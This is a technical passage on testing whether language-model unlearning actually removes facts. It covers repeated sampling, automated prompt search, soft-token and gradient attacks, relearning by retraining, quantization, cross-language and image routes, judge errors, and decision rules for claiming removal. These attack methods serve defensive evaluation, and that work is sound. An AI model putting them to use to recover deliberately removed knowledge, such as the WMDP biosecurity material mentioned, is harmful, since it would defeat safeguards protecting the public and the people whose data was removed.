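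In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a metric, defined as the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, this is the chance that at least one leaks. They drew n = 200 answers per question. If c of them leak, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, four leaks in 200 answers give an estimate of 0.69 for k = 50. Using the observed rate of 2% in the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 0.02)^50, gives 0.64. Estimates made this way are too low on average.

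The table shows some of the results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. An answer counted as a leak if a separate model judged that the correct answer followed from it. The last two columns show residual access, calculated by applying the formula to these scores.

| Model | Leak score, 1 answer | Leak score, 128 answers | Residual access, 1 answer | Residual access, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
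| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reference | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | −1.01 | −0.08 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | −1.41 | −2.20 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. NPO's score of 0.745 is less alarming than it looks, because a reference model that never saw the facts scored 0.622 by guessing. Sampling still raised NPO's measured residual access from 0.31 to 0.47. These ratios are unsteady, though, because with one answer the original model scored only 0.119 above the reference.

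RULE, the paper's own method, samples the model during unlearning and adds the leaking answers to the forget set. It reduced leakage of the forgotten facts far below the reference without lowering the score on retained facts. This result supports a claim that the model won't disclose the forgotten facts, but not a claim that it matches the reference.

One question in their news benchmark asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The reference model, retrained without the article, still "leaked" the right number, 669, at least once in 64 answers. Multiple-choice questions are worse, because random guessing among four options has a 94% chance of hitting the right one within ten tries. Repeated sampling therefore works best with free-form answers that are hard to guess.

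The sampling settings also change the result. *Top-p* sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. On TOFU, sampling more answers hardly increased leaks when top-p was 0.2, but clearly increased them when it was 1. A tester should use the settings that users will get and consider whether a user could recognise the right answer. Someone who sees the right phone number once among 49 wrong ones learns little if they cannot check it.

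### Letting a program search for prompts

Hand-written prompt suites cover only what their writers thought of. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. One language model rewrites a question, the unlearned model answers it, and a judge model scores how much of the removed answer the reply contains. The program keeps the best prompts and rewrites them again, for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. On TOFU, the program only needs to query the unlearned model, but on the WMDP biosecurity questions it also reads the probabilities that model assigns to the answer letters.

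The table gives the percentage of 400 TOFU facts that leaked. The middle column shows the result after 1,000 tries with no feedback from one to the next.

| Method | Plain question | 1,000 tries, no feedback | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.3 | 60.0 |
| NPO | 4.8 | 18.8 | 36.3 |
| AltPO | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.0 |
| Refusal training | 0.5 | 3.3 | 22.0 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 16.5 |
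| GradDiff | 0.0 | 1.8 | 8.3 |

On 100 WMDP questions, the search raised the success rate from 32% to 93% after refusal training, and from 25% to 60% after NPO. After SimNPO it rose only from 22% to 33%.

These figures probably overstate what the models still knew, because Rybak and colleagues did not run the search on a reference model, and the model that rewrites the prompts can see the correct answer. It is instructed not to include the answer, but a successful prompt printed in the paper does include it. The removed fact was that the invented author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, and the prompt contains the phrase "childhood in Karachi". The unlearned model had already named Karachi in reply to the plain question, but the plain test missed this leak because the judge scored the reply only 0.20. The search was then credited with recovering a detail that its own prompt had supplied.

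Other prompts hint at the answer. One asks which "universe" an author's work enchants, and the answer is Star Wars. Another gets the model to give a South Asian setting for Rajeev Majumdar's novels, which his name alone would suggest. On multiple-choice questions, the search stops as soon as the model gives the right letter the highest probability. Over thousands of rewordings, a model with no knowledge of the answer could sometimes do this by chance.

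A failed search is also weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. On one SimNPO model, three ways of dividing up the search found leaks for 42%, 47.5% and 51% of the facts, so the result depends partly on effort. A tester should state the number of prompts, run the same search on the reference model and reject any prompt that contains words from the answer. A stricter version searches for prompt wording using one set of facts and scores it on others, so that the answers used for scoring can't influence the search.

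Some programs use the model's gradients to search directly for a string of tokens, so they need access to its weights. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* examines an earlier result in which one 100-token string, placed before every WMDP biosecurity question, gave nearly 55% accuracy. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry at most about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle have held the answers. However, the search used fewer than ten questions, so it could not have encoded the answers to the rest. A more practical concern is that the gain depended on the answer format. A string of this kind gave 53.9% accuracy when the researchers scored answer letters, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out.

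Learned embeddings can carry far more information. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, added a few embeddings to each TOFU question and adjusted them until the model produced the correct answer. This took an average of 2.95 embeddings for a Llama 2 model trained on TOFU, 3.06 to 3.40 for seven unlearned versions, and 3.07 for a model never trained on TOFU. A single embedding could also make a model print 150 random characters. Getting an answer this way therefore doesn't show whether the model knew it.

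### Retraining on related and unrelated data

A *relearning test* briefly trains the unlearned model, then asks about the removed facts again. The tester needs the weights or a service that allows further training. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a milder form, in-context relearning, which puts related material in the prompt and needs only queries. In 2024, Doshi and Stickland recovered unlearned knowledge by putting five examples in the prompt, although some of their reported gains may have come from fixing the answer format.

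The choice of training data determines what a relearning test can show. *BLADE* (2026) trains on the forget set, so the model may have learned a correct answer during retraining rather than retained it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) is stricter and requires that the training data not directly answer the test questions. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) scores only facts left out of the retraining. It also compares methods at nearly the same accuracy before retraining, because a rise from 30% to 50% is hard to compare with one from 45% to 55%.

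Very little training can be enough to restore removed knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* cites a case in which RMU had cut accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model had 12% of its original advantage over guessing after RMU and 95% after the retraining.

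Data on the same subject might seem most likely to bring a fact back, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences mattered more. They made a Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether it would again give the authors' full names. They compared two kinds of retraining:

- **Same subject, different form.** These questions asked for other facts about the forgotten authors, such as a birthplace.
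- **Same form, different subject.** These questions asked for the full names of other authors, whom the model was meant to remember.

The second kind of training restored more names than the first with each of the three unlearning methods tested, even though only the first kind used text containing the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the second kind brought names back within a few updates, while the first kind brought back none even after many. This suggests that unlearning had mostly suppressed a way of answering, which practice on other people then restored. Long invented names are also hard to guess, so a name that returns after the second kind of training is good evidence that the model had kept it.

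The same researchers re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose results had suggested that retraining on closely related text works best for recovering removed knowledge. BLUR had compared datasets after one pass each, so larger datasets gave the model more training steps. When the researchers used equal numbers of steps and counted the best result at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On a Harry Potter benchmark, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters. Taking the best result from many steps biases the test towards finding recovery, so a control model needs to be retrained and scored the same way.

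*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* also found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when their format matches the one used for unlearning. Testers should include that format, or try several if they don't know it.

Relearning does not always succeed. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gave an attacker part of the forget set for retraining, and the model recovered little beyond that part. Before retraining, the model had answered none of 20 questions on one of the topics. A rival method designed to resist relearning did worse in the same study, where accuracy on the forget set rose to 58% after retraining.

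### Retraining models that handle pictures

*POPS* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines prompt search and retraining on vision-language models. The assumed attacker can read token probabilities, calculate gradients and train the model, but has no copy of the forget set. The method uses people the model should remember to search for a prompt ending, collects the unlearned model's own answers to prompts with that ending, and trains the model on those answers.

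After gradient ascent, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 39.2% of multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people. The full version of POPS raised this to 42.9%, while a version without pictures lowered it to 33.1%. The researchers conclude that the visual pathway is essential to the recovery.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. The original model scored 42.0%, and unlearning had removed only about 3 of its 17 points above chance. The retrained model scored higher than the original. Its accuracy on people it was meant to still know about also rose, from 33.9% to 37.9%, which suggests that retraining repaired general damage. The version without pictures left the model worse than no retraining, so that version's failure may reflect harm from the procedure and doesn't show that text routes were closed.

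The results are more convincing for MultiDelete, an unlearning method that breaks the links between pictures and text. POPS raised accuracy on the forgotten people from 31.4% to 38.8%, while accuracy on retained people fell from 37.2% to 29.9%. General repair cannot explain that pattern, but a control model that had never seen the forgotten people might also have improved. The benchmark was MLLMU-Bench, and Kwon and colleagues found that models had barely learned its facts.

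A damaged model can look resistant to knowledge recovery. After a second pass of gradient ascent, POPS no longer raised accuracy on the forgotten people, but accuracy on the retained people had fallen to 26.9%, close to guessing.

Liu and Zhang (2025, *Erased or Dormant?*) tried to reverse concept erasure in the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 using two kinds of retraining. One reverses the training objective of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) to strengthen the concept. The other, DreamBooth, teaches a generator a new subject from a few pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over ten objects.

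| Erasure method | Original | After erasure | Reversed ESD training | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 74.88 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

Restoring one object took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. This is strong evidence that erasure does not stop someone who has the weights and wants the concept back, but weaker evidence that the erased model still contained the concept, because DreamBooth uses pictures of the target to teach models things they do not know. On art styles, DreamBooth raised the similarity score for Rembrandt from 0.044 after ESD to 0.870, far above the original model's 0.186, so at least part of that score came from new learning.

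Reversed ESD training uses no pictures of the target, but it needs a noise prediction to aim for. In the paper's formula, this prediction comes from weights labelled differently from the erased model's, which suggests that the original model supplied it. But elsewhere Liu and Zhang say the signals come from within the erased model. If the original model supplied the prediction, the retraining may just have copied the concept back from it. A control model that never learned the objects would have helped settle the question for both kinds of retraining, but the study has none.

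### Telling recovery from fresh teaching

Retraining can improve a model's answers about facts it never learned. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* shows this with Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark existed. After the researchers trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, its accuracy rose significantly on questions it had not seen. They attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the benchmark. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might mistake it for the return of removed knowledge.

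The remedy is to treat the reference model the same way, with the same data, number of steps and rule for choosing the best result. The invented scores below are for questions the retraining data do not answer.

| | Original | Reference | Unlearned | Residual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| After retraining | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The reference model gained 0.15 from the retraining alone. The unlearned model gained 0.48, and the obvious explanation for most of that rise is retained knowledge. If the reference model had risen to 0.55, residual access after retraining would have been only (0.60 − 0.55) / (0.85 − 0.55) = 0.17, and most of the apparent recovery would have been new learning from the retraining.

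If the retraining data do include the removed facts, both models will eventually learn them, so the tester compares how many training steps each model needs to reach, say, 80% accuracy. Unlearning may also have damaged the model's ability to learn, which would hide retained knowledge, so the tester should also teach both models facts that are new to both. If the unlearned model relearns the old facts faster than the reference but learns the new ones no faster, it has probably kept some of the removed knowledge.

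Without a reference model, testers can use never-learned facts that are as easy to guess as the removed ones as the control, as in Yang and Yeung's test. For prompt search, they give the search program a made-up answer and count how often it gets the unlearned model to output that answer. If the program succeeds for 15% of the made-up facts and 22% of the removed ones, little of the 22% is evidence that the model remembers the removed facts.

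### Compressing the weights

Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits, which makes the model smaller and less expensive to run. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, note that this compression, called *quantization*, can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge, citing the 2025 work *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*.

A likely explanation is that unlearning changes many weights so little that rounding erases the difference. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.412 to 0.438 and the compressed model stores one decimal place, both values round to 0.4.

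Compressing a model by rounding adds no information about the removed facts, so if a hard-to-guess fact comes back afterward, that is good evidence that the model had kept it. Compression can also make a model worse in general, which could hide a leak, so the tester should compress the original and reference models in the same way.

Anyone with the weights can run this test. It matters for ordinary users too, because a developer may check the full model and then offer a compressed one. The tester should check every version that users will receive.

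### Whether retraining is a fair test when users can only send queries

A relearning test lets the tester retrain the model, which people who only send queries cannot do. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* recommends designing tests around the ways future users will interact with the model. By that standard, if a developer claims only that queries cannot retrieve the removed facts, recovering them through retraining does not refute the claim, because there may still be no prompt that retrieves them.

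Relearning results may not predict how much knowledge a prompt search can recover. Rybak and colleagues took two models, one unlearned with NPO and the other with SimNPO, and retrained both on a small amount of WMDP material. The recovery curves were similar, but their prompt search succeeded on 60% of questions for the NPO model and 33% for the SimNPO model. The comparison covers only one pair of models and has no control for the search, but it is a reason not to use relearning as a substitute for testing prompts.

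*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* treats retraining as an upper bound on what other attacks can recover, because retraining changes the weights directly. No prompt search can try every prompt, so if a model relearns removed facts no faster than a control, that gives some assurance that untried prompts won't recover them either. The bound is loose because it also counts anything the model learned from the retraining itself.

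Developers also retrain their own models, for example to improve a chatbot's manner or add recent news. The experiments with five retain-set examples and with filler text suggest that such training on unrelated data can accidentally undo unlearning. Users who can only send queries could then get the removed facts.

If a developer claims only that users cannot get the knowledge by querying the model, a failed relearning test seems best treated as a warning. The developer should then search harder for prompts that recover the knowledge and repeat the whole check after each update. If people can download the weights or train the model through a service, or if the developer claims that the knowledge is gone from the model, retraining is a fair test and a failure counts against the claim.

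## Scoring the results and deciding whether the removal holds

Testing 400 facts through ten input routes produces 4,000 replies from each model. The tester must decide which replies reveal a fact, combine those decisions across routes, and then judge whether the removal holds. A mistake at any step can lead the tester to pass a model that still reveals the facts, or fail one that doesn't.

### Scoring a single answer

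*Exact match* counts a reply as correct only if its text is identical to the correct answer. This suits birth years and multiple-choice letters, but it misses a leak if the model puts the year in a sentence or writes it in Hindi digits. It can also miss a leak when grammar changes the form of a word. For example, a model asked in Russian where someone was born may correctly reply "v Moskve" when the answer key has "Moskva".

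*Word overlap* scores, such as ROUGE and BLEU, measure how much wording the reply shares with the correct answer. They allow for different phrasing, but they also count matching words around the fact. For example, one of TOFU's invented authors has a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother. A model that Gupta and colleagues tested gave the parents' jobs as architect and journalist, yet its reply contained 11 of the correct answer's 14 words in the right order. That is an overlap of nearly 0.8, and the researchers' multilingual test counted anything above 0.3 as a leak. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *CAUSE* that changing the input can also raise the overlap without bringing the fact back, because the model may replace "I don't know" with a wrong answer.

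Overlap scores also depend on how the software divides text into words. According to *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025), a common ROUGE package can give scores at or near zero for non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a suitable tokenizer (a program that splits text into units). *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) describes a "Zero-ROUGE phenomenon" with Bengali text. The problem is different in Chinese, which does not need spaces between words. A scorer that splits only at spaces treats a whole Chinese phrase as one word, so one extra character can reduce the score to zero. *M2QA* (2024) added a Chinese word splitter to its scoring for this reason.

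A better tokenizer does not always make an overlap score meaningful. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries, found that better tokenization raised ROUGE-L's correlation with ratings of completeness from −0.23 to 0.08 in languages such as Hebrew and Arabic, which is still almost no relationship. So a leak rate of zero in Arabic under an overlap score is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone until the tester has confirmed that a correct Arabic answer would score highly.

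*Answer likelihood* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, usually adjusted for length. It can detect knowledge that does not appear in the reply, but the tester needs access to token probabilities, and predictable words inflate the score. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gives nine routine ones a probability of 0.95 each and the one that carries the fact only 0.01. The adjusted score is (0.95⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) = 0.60, which looks like a serious leak. If another script splits the fact-carrying word into five tokens, and the last four get 0.95 each because they are easy to predict from the first, the score rises to 0.69 even though the model knows no more. Scores in two languages are therefore not directly comparable. Measuring residual access against a reference model on the same route or scoring only the tokens that carry the fact removes much of this effect.

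Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) took the second approach for their own score in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, and compared 20 scores in all. They tested how well each score distinguished 30 small models trained on TOFU's forget set from 30 that were not trained on it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE reached 0.72 and answer likelihood 0.82. *Extraction strength*, the share of the correct answer that the model can complete word for word when given the beginning, reached 0.89, and TOFU's truth ratio reached 0.95. But when the researchers briefly retrained unlearned models, the truth ratio scored only 0.23 out of 1 for stability, compared with 0.77 for extraction strength.

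*OpenUnlearning* (2025) found extraction strength to be the most reliable score overall, but that ranking may not carry over to other kinds of model. When *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 scores on models that handle images, BLEU ranked first. Using two scores that fail in different ways seems safer than relying on the top-ranked score from one comparison.

### How often a judge model is wrong

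A *judge model* is a language model that reads the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply reveals the fact. It can recognise paraphrases and work across languages. Hwang and colleagues translated both the reply and the correct answer into English before asking a judge whether they meant the same. The result then doesn't depend on how well the judge reads a language such as Tamil, but translation errors can affect it.

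Gupta and colleagues audited their judge on ten replies, which they chose to cover all four unlearning methods and all eight prompt suites. One person labelled the replies without seeing the judge's scores. The automatic decision, which counted any score above 0.2 as a leak, agreed with the human on seven. These are the other three:

| Question | Correct answer | Model's reply | Judge's score | Error |
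|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' occupations | Florist and game developer | Architect and journalist | 0.739 | False leak |
| Genre | African American | Computer programming | 0.213 | False leak |
| Identity | LGBTQ+ | LGBTQ+, then a long disclaimer | 0.190 | Missed leak |

Two of the scores are very close to the 0.2 cut-off, but no cut-off would have matched the human on more than eight of these ten replies, because the wrong answer about the parents scored higher than five of the six real leaks. The judge seems to have given that answer a high score because it had the right form. Gupta and colleagues take some reassurance from a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L over 1,280 replies. That correlation would also be high if the judge were mostly responding to shared wording, so it is weak evidence that the judge checks facts. The researchers acknowledge that ten hand-picked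 replies cannot give an error rate.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* compares its judge with a human on a larger sample. The judge splits each correct answer into separate facts and marks each one as not disclosed, partly disclosed or fully disclosed. On 192 facts, it gave the same mark as the human 81.8% of the time. Agreement on full leaks was 94.7%, but the judge's rate for any disclosure, full or partial, was 11.4 percentage points below the human's. The choice of whether to count partial leaks matters at least as much as the judge's errors. In one set of tests on Tiny Aya, 29% of replies leaked fully and 52% leaked at least in part.

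The same judge separately marks replies that are gibberish or in the wrong language. A correct answer in English to a Hindi question still counts as disclosure because the user has received the fact. Gibberish discloses nothing, but if a route produces mostly gibberish, the model is damaged and the result should not count as clean removal.

False leaks distort the measured leak rate most when real leaks are rare. Suppose a judge catches 95% of real leaks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. If 20 of 1,000 replies leak, it will flag 19 of those and 49 harmless ones, so the measured leak rate will be 6.8% when the true rate is 2%. If a route has few flagged replies, a person can read them all. The tester should also have someone read a random sample of the unflagged replies in each language, because a judge that works well in English may miss leaks in Swahili.

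### Why an average over routes misleads

The simplest summary is the average leak rate over all routes, but an average can hide a route that still leaks. Li and colleagues report results for models trained to forget using questions about pictures. After unlearning with GradDiff, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank items fell from 88% to 36% with a picture and from 74% to 70% with text alone. The average fell from 81% to 53%, which suggests partial forgetting on both routes, although accuracy with text alone barely changed.

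Even when every route has the same leak rate, the average does not show how many facts a user could get by trying them all. For that, the tester needs the *any-route leak rate*, the share of target facts that leak on at least one tested route. Suppose there are 400 facts and ten routes, and each route leaks 5% of the facts:

| How the leaks overlap | Facts that leak somewhere | Any-route leak rate |
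|---|---|---|
| The same 20 facts leak on every route | 20 | 5% |
| Leaks are independent | about 160 | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% |
| No fact leaks on more than one route | 200 | 50% |

The average is 5% in every row. Only a record of each fact on each route can tell these cases apart.

Judging errors also raise the any-route rate. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, a model with none of the removed knowledge would have an any-route rate of about 18% over ten routes, assuming the errors are independent. Lucky guesses have the same effect. The tester should therefore calculate the rate for the reference model too, and compare models only on the same set of routes.

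### Facts that persist in another language

Hwang and colleagues designed the *Knowledge Persistence Score* (KPS) to measure how often a fact that seems forgotten in one language is still available in another. For a base language a and a comparison language b, they calculate

ps(a, b) = (facts the model fails to give in a but gives in b) / (facts the model fails to give in a)

KPS is the average of ps(a, b) over all the comparison languages, and lower is better. Here is an invented example with five facts that the developer tried to remove:

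| Fact | English | German | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | not given | given | not given |
| Occupation | not given | not given | not given |
| Pet | not given | not given | given |
| Hobby | not given | given | not given |
| Home city | given | given | given |

The model fails to give four of the five facts in English. It gives two of those four in German and one in Hebrew, so ps is 2/4 = 0.50 for German and 1/4 = 0.25 for Hebrew, and KPS, their average, is 0.375. The any-route leak rate is much higher, at 4/5 = 80%. KPS is lower partly because it leaves out the home city, which leaked in English, and partly because averaging over languages gives less weight to a fact that persists in only one of them.

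The study taught a Llama model facts about invented people in eight languages, then applied unlearning in all eight. It held Afrikaans and Spanish out of both steps. The table gives KPS after negative preference optimisation (NPO), first for the other seven taught languages and then for the two held-out languages.

| Base language | 1% forget set | 3% forget set | 5% forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
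| English | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Tamil | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.44 / 0.19 | 0.40 / 0.19 |
| Average of all eight | 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.37 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.15 |

Some facts from every base language persisted, even though the unlearning had covered eight languages directly. Persistence was lowest with the smallest forget set. It was also lower in the held-out languages, probably because little knowledge had reached them in the first place.

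The gap between English and Tamil needs careful interpretation because KPS treats every fact the model fails to give as forgotten, including facts the original model could not have given in that language. A model with weak Tamil will fail many questions in Tamil that it answers in German, which raises KPS whether or not the unlearning worked. Counting only facts that the original model gave in both languages would remove this problem.

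Their other measure, the *Knowledge Separability Score* (KSS), tests whether the model has forgotten the right facts. Each fact gets a forgetting score, which is 1 minus the share of languages in which the model gives it. Another version of the score uses answer likelihood. KSS-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen forget-set fact has a higher forgetting score than a randomly chosen retained one. With the likelihood version and the 1% forget set, NPO's KSS-ROC was 0.99 in the taught languages but only 0.70 in the held-out ones.

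Because retained facts far outnumber those meant to be forgotten, Hwang and colleagues also report KSS-PR, which falls when many retained facts look forgotten. Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, had a KSS-ROC of 0.91 in the taught languages but a KSS-PR of 0.12, while NPO's KSS-PR was 0.88. Pruning separated the two groups fairly well overall, but it damaged so many retained facts that they outnumbered the small forget set.

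A high KSS does not guarantee that nothing leaks. If every forget-set fact leaked in exactly one of eight languages, each would have a forgetting score of 0.875. If the model also still gave every retained fact in at least two languages, KSS would be a perfect 1, even though the any-route leak rate would be 100%. KSS is useful for detecting collateral damage, but the any-route rate is a better basis for a privacy claim.

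### Facts recovered through text, pictures or both

Li and colleagues applied the any-route idea to pictures and text when they evaluated CAUSE, their own unlearning method. They asked about 149 forgotten facts in two ways, once with a picture and once with text alone, and used the wording of each reply to decide whether it recovered the fact. They report three rates:

- **Any-route recovery** is the share of facts recovered through at least one of the two routes.
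- **Both-route recovery** is the share recovered through both.
- **Route discordance** is the share recovered through exactly one, which equals the any-route rate minus the both-route rate.

For CAUSE, these were 20.1%, 6.0% and 14.1%, or 30, 9 and 21 facts. The any-route and both-route rates together equal the sum of the two routes' separate rates, so the average for one route was about 13%. Reporting only that average would have missed a third of the facts a user could recover by trying both routes. If leaks had been independent, at most three facts would probably have leaked on both routes, but nine did. Real leaks can therefore overlap more than the independent case in the ten-route example assumes, though the overlap here was still far from complete.

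Any-route recovery is a stricter test than both-route recovery, which a developer could lower to zero by closing one route and leaving the other open. A claim that users cannot get the facts therefore depends on the any-route rate. Neither rate measures whether the model kept what it should. When Li and colleagues removed the parts of CAUSE that protect retained facts, any-route recovery fell to 11.4%, the lowest rate in that comparison, but recovery of retained facts also fell, from 66.7% to 47.9%.

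### How many questions are enough

The leak rate can be above zero even when a test finds no leaks. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Questions without a leak | Highest compatible leak rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
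| 300 | 1.0% |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Gupta and colleagues' 40 questions concern only two authors, and if unlearning tends to succeed or fail for a whole person at once, the questions are closer to a sample of two than of 40. Spreading the questions over more people gives better evidence than asking more questions about the same people. Repeating a question shows whether one fact leaks occasionally, but it does not add facts to the sample.

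A claim about several routes together requires more questions. To be 95% confident that all ten routes have leak rates below 1%, a simple correction requires 99.5% confidence on each, which means 528 questions per route without a leak instead of 299. If the claim covers a fixed list of facts and the tester has tried them all, no facts remain untested, but other wordings could still produce leaks.

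### A decision rule

Lizzo and Heck judge each input route, here a language, separately. A language passes if its TOFU forget quality score, which is a p-value, is above 0.1. Separate verdicts are a good idea, but this criterion wrongly presumes that the removal worked unless the test shows otherwise, so using fewer questions makes a pass more likely.

A safer rule starts with a maximum acceptable leak rate, chosen before the test. On each route, the tester counts only facts that the original model gave, and then reaches one of three verdicts:

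1. **Fail.** The leak rate is above the limit even at the low end of its margin of error, after a person has confirmed the leaks.
2. **Pass.** The leak rate is below the limit even at the high end, and the model still answers retained questions on this route.
3. **Uninformative.** Anything else, such as a route the original model could hardly use, too few questions, a scoring method that does not work in that language, or a model too damaged to answer.

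Here are invented results for facts that are hard to guess, with a limit of 2%:

| Route | Facts the original model gave | Of these, leaked after unlearning | Plausible leak rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 300 | 0 | up to 1% | Pass |
| Typed German | 290 | 23 | at least 5% | Fail |
| Photograph | 40 | 0 | up to 7% | Uninformative |
| Spoken Swahili | 3 | 0 | up to 63% | Uninformative |

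Three of the four routes had no leaks, but only one of them passes. For facts a model can guess, the tester compares the leak rate with the reference model's rate on the same facts instead of with zero.

The removal holds only if every route named in the claim passes, however good the average is. If a route's results are uninformative, the developer must test that route better or take it out of the claim. Typed English is the only route this developer could claim today. If the claim is that no listed fact will ever leak, a single confirmed leak is a failure.

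### The cost of a false alarm

When many routes are tested, a rule that requires the model to pass on every route will sometimes fail a good model. If each of ten routes has an independent 5% chance of a false failure, at least one will occur about 40% of the time.

The developer may respond to leaks by unlearning more heavily or in more languages, which can damage the model. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, the models had learned the facts in six languages. Extending the unlearning from English to all six cut full leaks from 55% to 14% of replies but raised gibberish from 3% to 17%. This trade was worthwhile for some purposes because the leaks were real. If the apparent leaks had been errors in judging the replies, the extra unlearning would have damaged the model with no benefit.

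Retesting usually takes much less work than an unnecessary repair. Before changing the model, the tester should have someone read the replies that appeared to leak, check whether the reference model gives the same answers, and retest the failed route with facts held back for this purpose. The retest needs enough questions to detect a real leak again, because a small one could miss it by chance.

How much doubt is acceptable depends on the target. A missed leak of someone's home address could cause irreversible harm, so even an unconfirmed leak is a good reason to delay the release while the tester checks. If the target is a novelist's genre, a few unconfirmed leaks matter less than a repair that makes the model worse for everyone.

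## Repairing an open route and testing again

A developer who confirms a leak can repair the model in three main ways: unlearn again with the failed route included, change which parts of the model the unlearning edits, or intervene while the model generates output, without changing its weights. Each repair loses some retained knowledge or lowers output quality, and some give no protection against people who can download the model. If no repair is worth the loss, the developer can stop accepting that kind of input or exclude the route from the claim that the knowledge was removed.

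### Unlearning on more routes

The obvious repair for a leak in German is to unlearn in German too. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* tested how well this works on nine models, each trained on TOFU's invented facts in six languages. It compared unlearning in English only, in three of the languages, and in all six. The table's last column shows the fall in the probability of the correct answer on retained facts, averaged over the six languages.

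| Languages used in the unlearning | Full leaks | Gibberish | Loss on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.553 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Best three | 0.196 | 0.129 | 0.105 |
| All six | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all six languages gave the fewest leaks but the most gibberish. The gibberish figure appears to cover only replies about the forget set, where nonsense does less harm than elsewhere. The paper also says that unlearning in every language does more damage to retained facts, but the measured loss of those facts was about the same as with English alone and was higher only in comparison with the best three languages.

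Using three languages produced most of the improvement, but the researchers picked the best three after seeing results for all 20 possible sets. A developer who has to choose in advance would probably do worse.

Adding a route to the unlearning can do much more damage than this. In tests by Li and colleagues, unlearning with GradDiff on picture questions left 70% of the target facts available through text alone. Training on both picture and text-only questions cut that to 28%. But text-only accuracy on facts the model was meant to keep was 33% instead of 67%, so much of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

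### Choosing a few languages with COVER

COVER, the method that *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* proposes, tries to pick a good small set of languages without running every combination. It needs only harmless questions from the retain set, translated into each language, and a copy of the model whose internal activity the developer can read:

1. For each pair of languages, measure how similar the model's internal activity is for a question and its translation. Subtract the similarity to the closest wrong match, meaning a different question in the second language. If the two similarities are 0.80 and 0.65, the margin is 0.15.
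2. Average the margins over all the questions. A large average suggests that the model treats the two languages alike, so forgetting should carry over from one to the other.
3. For each candidate set of three languages, give every language outside the set its best margin from any language inside it.
4. Score the set on how well it covers the languages outside it, and choose the set with the highest score.

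The simplest score is the average of the best margins. The full version of COVER combines six such features, using weights learned from 180 earlier unlearning results.

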